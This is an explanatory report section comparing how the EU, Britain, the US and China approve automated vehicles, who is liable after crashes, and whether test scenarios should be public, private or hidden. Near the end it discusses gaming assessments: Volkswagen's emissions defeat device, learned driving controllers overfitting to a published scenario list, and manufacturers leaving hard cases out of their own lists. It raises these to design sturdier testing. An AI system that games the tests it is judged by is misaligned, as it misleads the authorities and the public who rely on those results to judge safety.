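In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers driverless vehicles in a predefined area, on a fixed route between two points, and in automated valet parking. The manufacturer must state that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk, which the regulation defines as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service.

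The EU regulation relies more on listed scenarios than the UN rules do. Its annex on assessment contains a minimum set, including lane changes, turns and emergency manoeuvres, with parameters that manufacturers and authorities can both use. The manufacturer adds any other scenarios its operating domain requires.

The technical requirements also include an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the zero-failure formula, showing this with 95% confidence would take 30 million hours without a death, or about eight years for a thousand cars driving ten hours a day. An authority approving a new system therefore has to rely mostly on scenarios, simulations and judgement to decide whether it meets the target.

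The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) published an interpretation of the regulation in early 2024. One appendix explains how scenario testing fits with other ways of demonstrating safety, and another covers safety targets and acceptance criteria. A second addendum by the European Commission (2025) gives guidance on the authority's own tests and on the operating domain. This guidance helps authorities in different countries ask similar questions, but each manufacturer still has to justify a safety target for its own service.

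EU approval originally covered only small series, and in 2022 the European Commission planned to write requirements for unlimited production by July 2024. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March 2026. According to *EU ADS Type Approval* (2026), a summary on a personal website, the amendment begins to lift the limit for valet parking. Member states still decide where approved vehicles may drive.

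### Approval in Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to have an authorisation in addition to ordinary vehicle approval. To be authorised as self-driving, a vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally without a person controlling or monitoring it. The Act's safety principles must be designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In 2025 the government set a target of putting the whole Act into operation in the second half of 2027.

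Under the Act, an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. A person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drove itself, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance. A company that withholds safety information from the authority, or gives it false information, can be guilty of a crime, and so can the individual it nominated to answer for that information.

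Vehicles without normal controls also need new technical approval procedures. TRL's *Approval Standards for AVs Non ADS Requirements overview report* proposes a six-step process for the manufacturer and the Vehicle Certification Agency, from choosing an approval scheme to additional checks after the decision. It covers the vehicle itself, such as its structure and equipment, but not the driving system, which falls under other rules.

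### Self-certification and permits in the United States

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, which cover brakes, lights, crash protection and the like. Inside Global Tech found no federal safety rule for automated driving systems in force as of May 2026, so no federal official has to read a safety case before a company launches a controller. NHTSA can investigate defects and require a recall, as it did with several of the failures described earlier.

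NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) asked in January whether the draft global text was technically sound, conflicted with American standards or would hinder innovation. Now that the text is in the registry, the agency expects each party to start its national process for adopting some or all of it. A party that cannot do so must explain why in writing, so the American vote for the text does not guarantee an American rule.

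NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, which a company could ignore without breaking a rule. It opened a public consultation on 31 July 2026, which runs until 31 July 2027, and plans to publish drafts chapter by chapter. The chapters may cover safety cases, validation, roadworks and emergency responders, and several of these subjects match the recent recalls. Separately, in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA seeks to reinstate the collection of incident reports from automated vehicles, with changes.

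Some states require more. California requires a company to get a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test or deploy driverless cars, and another from the Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers. To deploy the cars, the company must certify that it has tested them and is satisfied that they are safe. The state can withdraw or restrict a permit much faster than the federal government can change a rule, as it did with Cruise and Waymo.

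### Permits and the national standard in China

China combines national permission for a vehicle with local permission for the roads it uses. In December 2025, its industry ministry allowed the first two car models with Level 3 systems, which drive the car but may ask a person to take over. Each model could use its system only on specified roads. Cities also issue permits for driverless taxis.

A mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026, will make the technical requirements more uniform. GlobalAutoRegs reports that China published it on 30 July 2026. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. It covers Level 3 systems and Level 4 systems, which do not rely on a person to take over. If the person in a Level 3 car does not respond, the car must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre and be able to change lane to do so.

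China's representative told the UN working party in January that the national rules would follow the draft global text but add more detailed provisions. Detailed rules make manufacturers easier to compare but can fall behind a technology that changes every few months.

### Who pays after a crash

None of these approvals shows that the manufacturer is free from blame if the car later injures someone. National or state law decides who pays:

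| Place | Decision before launch | Liability after a crash |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Type-approval authority, then the member state for road use | National traffic and insurance law; the manufacturer can be liable for a defective product |
| Britain | Vehicle approval and authorisation as self-driving | The insurer pays the victim and can recover the money from whoever was responsible |
| United States | Manufacturer certifies; some states require permits | State law; meeting a federal standard does not remove liability |
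| China | National and local permission | National law and local rules; in Shenzhen, the owner or manager of a driverless car pays first and can claim against the manufacturer |

The EU's new product liability rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treat software as a product. A victim may therefore bring a claim over a faulty controller even if the brakes and steering worked. In Britain, the victim does not have to find the fault in the software before the insurer pays. This helps considerably with a learned controller, because even its developers may struggle to explain why it failed.

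### Whose scenarios should decide

In 2019, Britain proposed a regulators' catalogue of scenarios, which the UN's economic commission would have stored under the direct oversight of the participating countries. France supported the idea, and Japan's representative said the forum already shared this vision. Germany was interested but warned that building a database was difficult.

Despite the earlier support, by November 2023 the group responsible for test methods would not create a catalogue. It saw a possible need for one but lacked time and expected trouble maintaining it. Even Britain was still considering whether the UN needed a catalogue, and its representative asked how countries would use it and who would maintain it.

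Countries then settled for exchanging information. UNECE's *Scenario-based assessments* (2026) reports that a workshop in Paris in November 2025 started with the idea of using a database but moved to an information-sharing tool to help people create scenarios. Most speakers supported the new plan, while Japan and the United States questioned which group should carry it out. UNECE's *Report of the GRVA workshop on scenarios* explicitly rules out a catalogue, regulatory scenarios and methods for deriving them.

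A common list would let an authority compare systems directly. For example, two systems might run the same 600 cut-ins, with one crashing three times and the other 30 times. Outside researchers could also read the list and point out what is missing, such as a car with a trailer. With private lists, the public cannot tell whether two companies' systems faced equally hard tests when both companies report 99% success.

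The main weakness of a public list is that developers can train on it. Volkswagen used software that recognised the laboratory emissions test and reduced pollution mainly during the test. Repeated use of the same list can similarly produce a learned controller that performs well mainly on the listed scenarios, even if nobody intends it. A fixed list also suits some systems badly. A shuttle that drives at 20 km/h around a hospital needs scenarios with wheelchairs and ambulances, not 600 motorway cut-ins.

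The manufacturer's own list can fit the shuttle much better, because its engineers know where the sensors have blind spots and which situations have caused trouble before. But they also have a commercial reason to leave some of those situations out, or to define categories so broadly that one easy test counts as covering a difficult condition. An assessor can look for these gaps, but only in material that the manufacturer selected.

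Hidden tests would reduce both problems. An authority could publish the ranges for a logical cut-in scenario but choose the concrete values only after the company has frozen its software. Developers could still train on the whole range, which is desirable, but could not prepare for the exact tests. If the controller fails in 2% of that range, 149 tests drawn at random from it have a 95% chance of including at least one failure.

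Fresh values do not test a controller on unpublished kinds of situation, so the authority would also need a few secret scenario types, such as one involving a kind of trailer missing from the standard list. Keeping them secret is hard. The test has to run in the manufacturer's simulator with its sensor models, so the manufacturer's engineers may see the file. A company that fails will also want to know why, and may need the details to challenge the decision. The authority can witness the tests, move some to a track and replace each secret scenario after use, but replacement takes skilled staff and money.

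It seems most practical to combine a short common list of scenarios with the manufacturer's own scenarios and with freshly drawn variations. The common list makes systems comparable, and the fresh variations reduce the benefit of training for particular tests. The EU already has a minimum set to build on, and the Commission's and SAE's explanations of confirmatory testing allow an assessor to add variations. Since the UN workshops have ruled out writing scenarios together, each granting authority will have to supply the secret ones itself.
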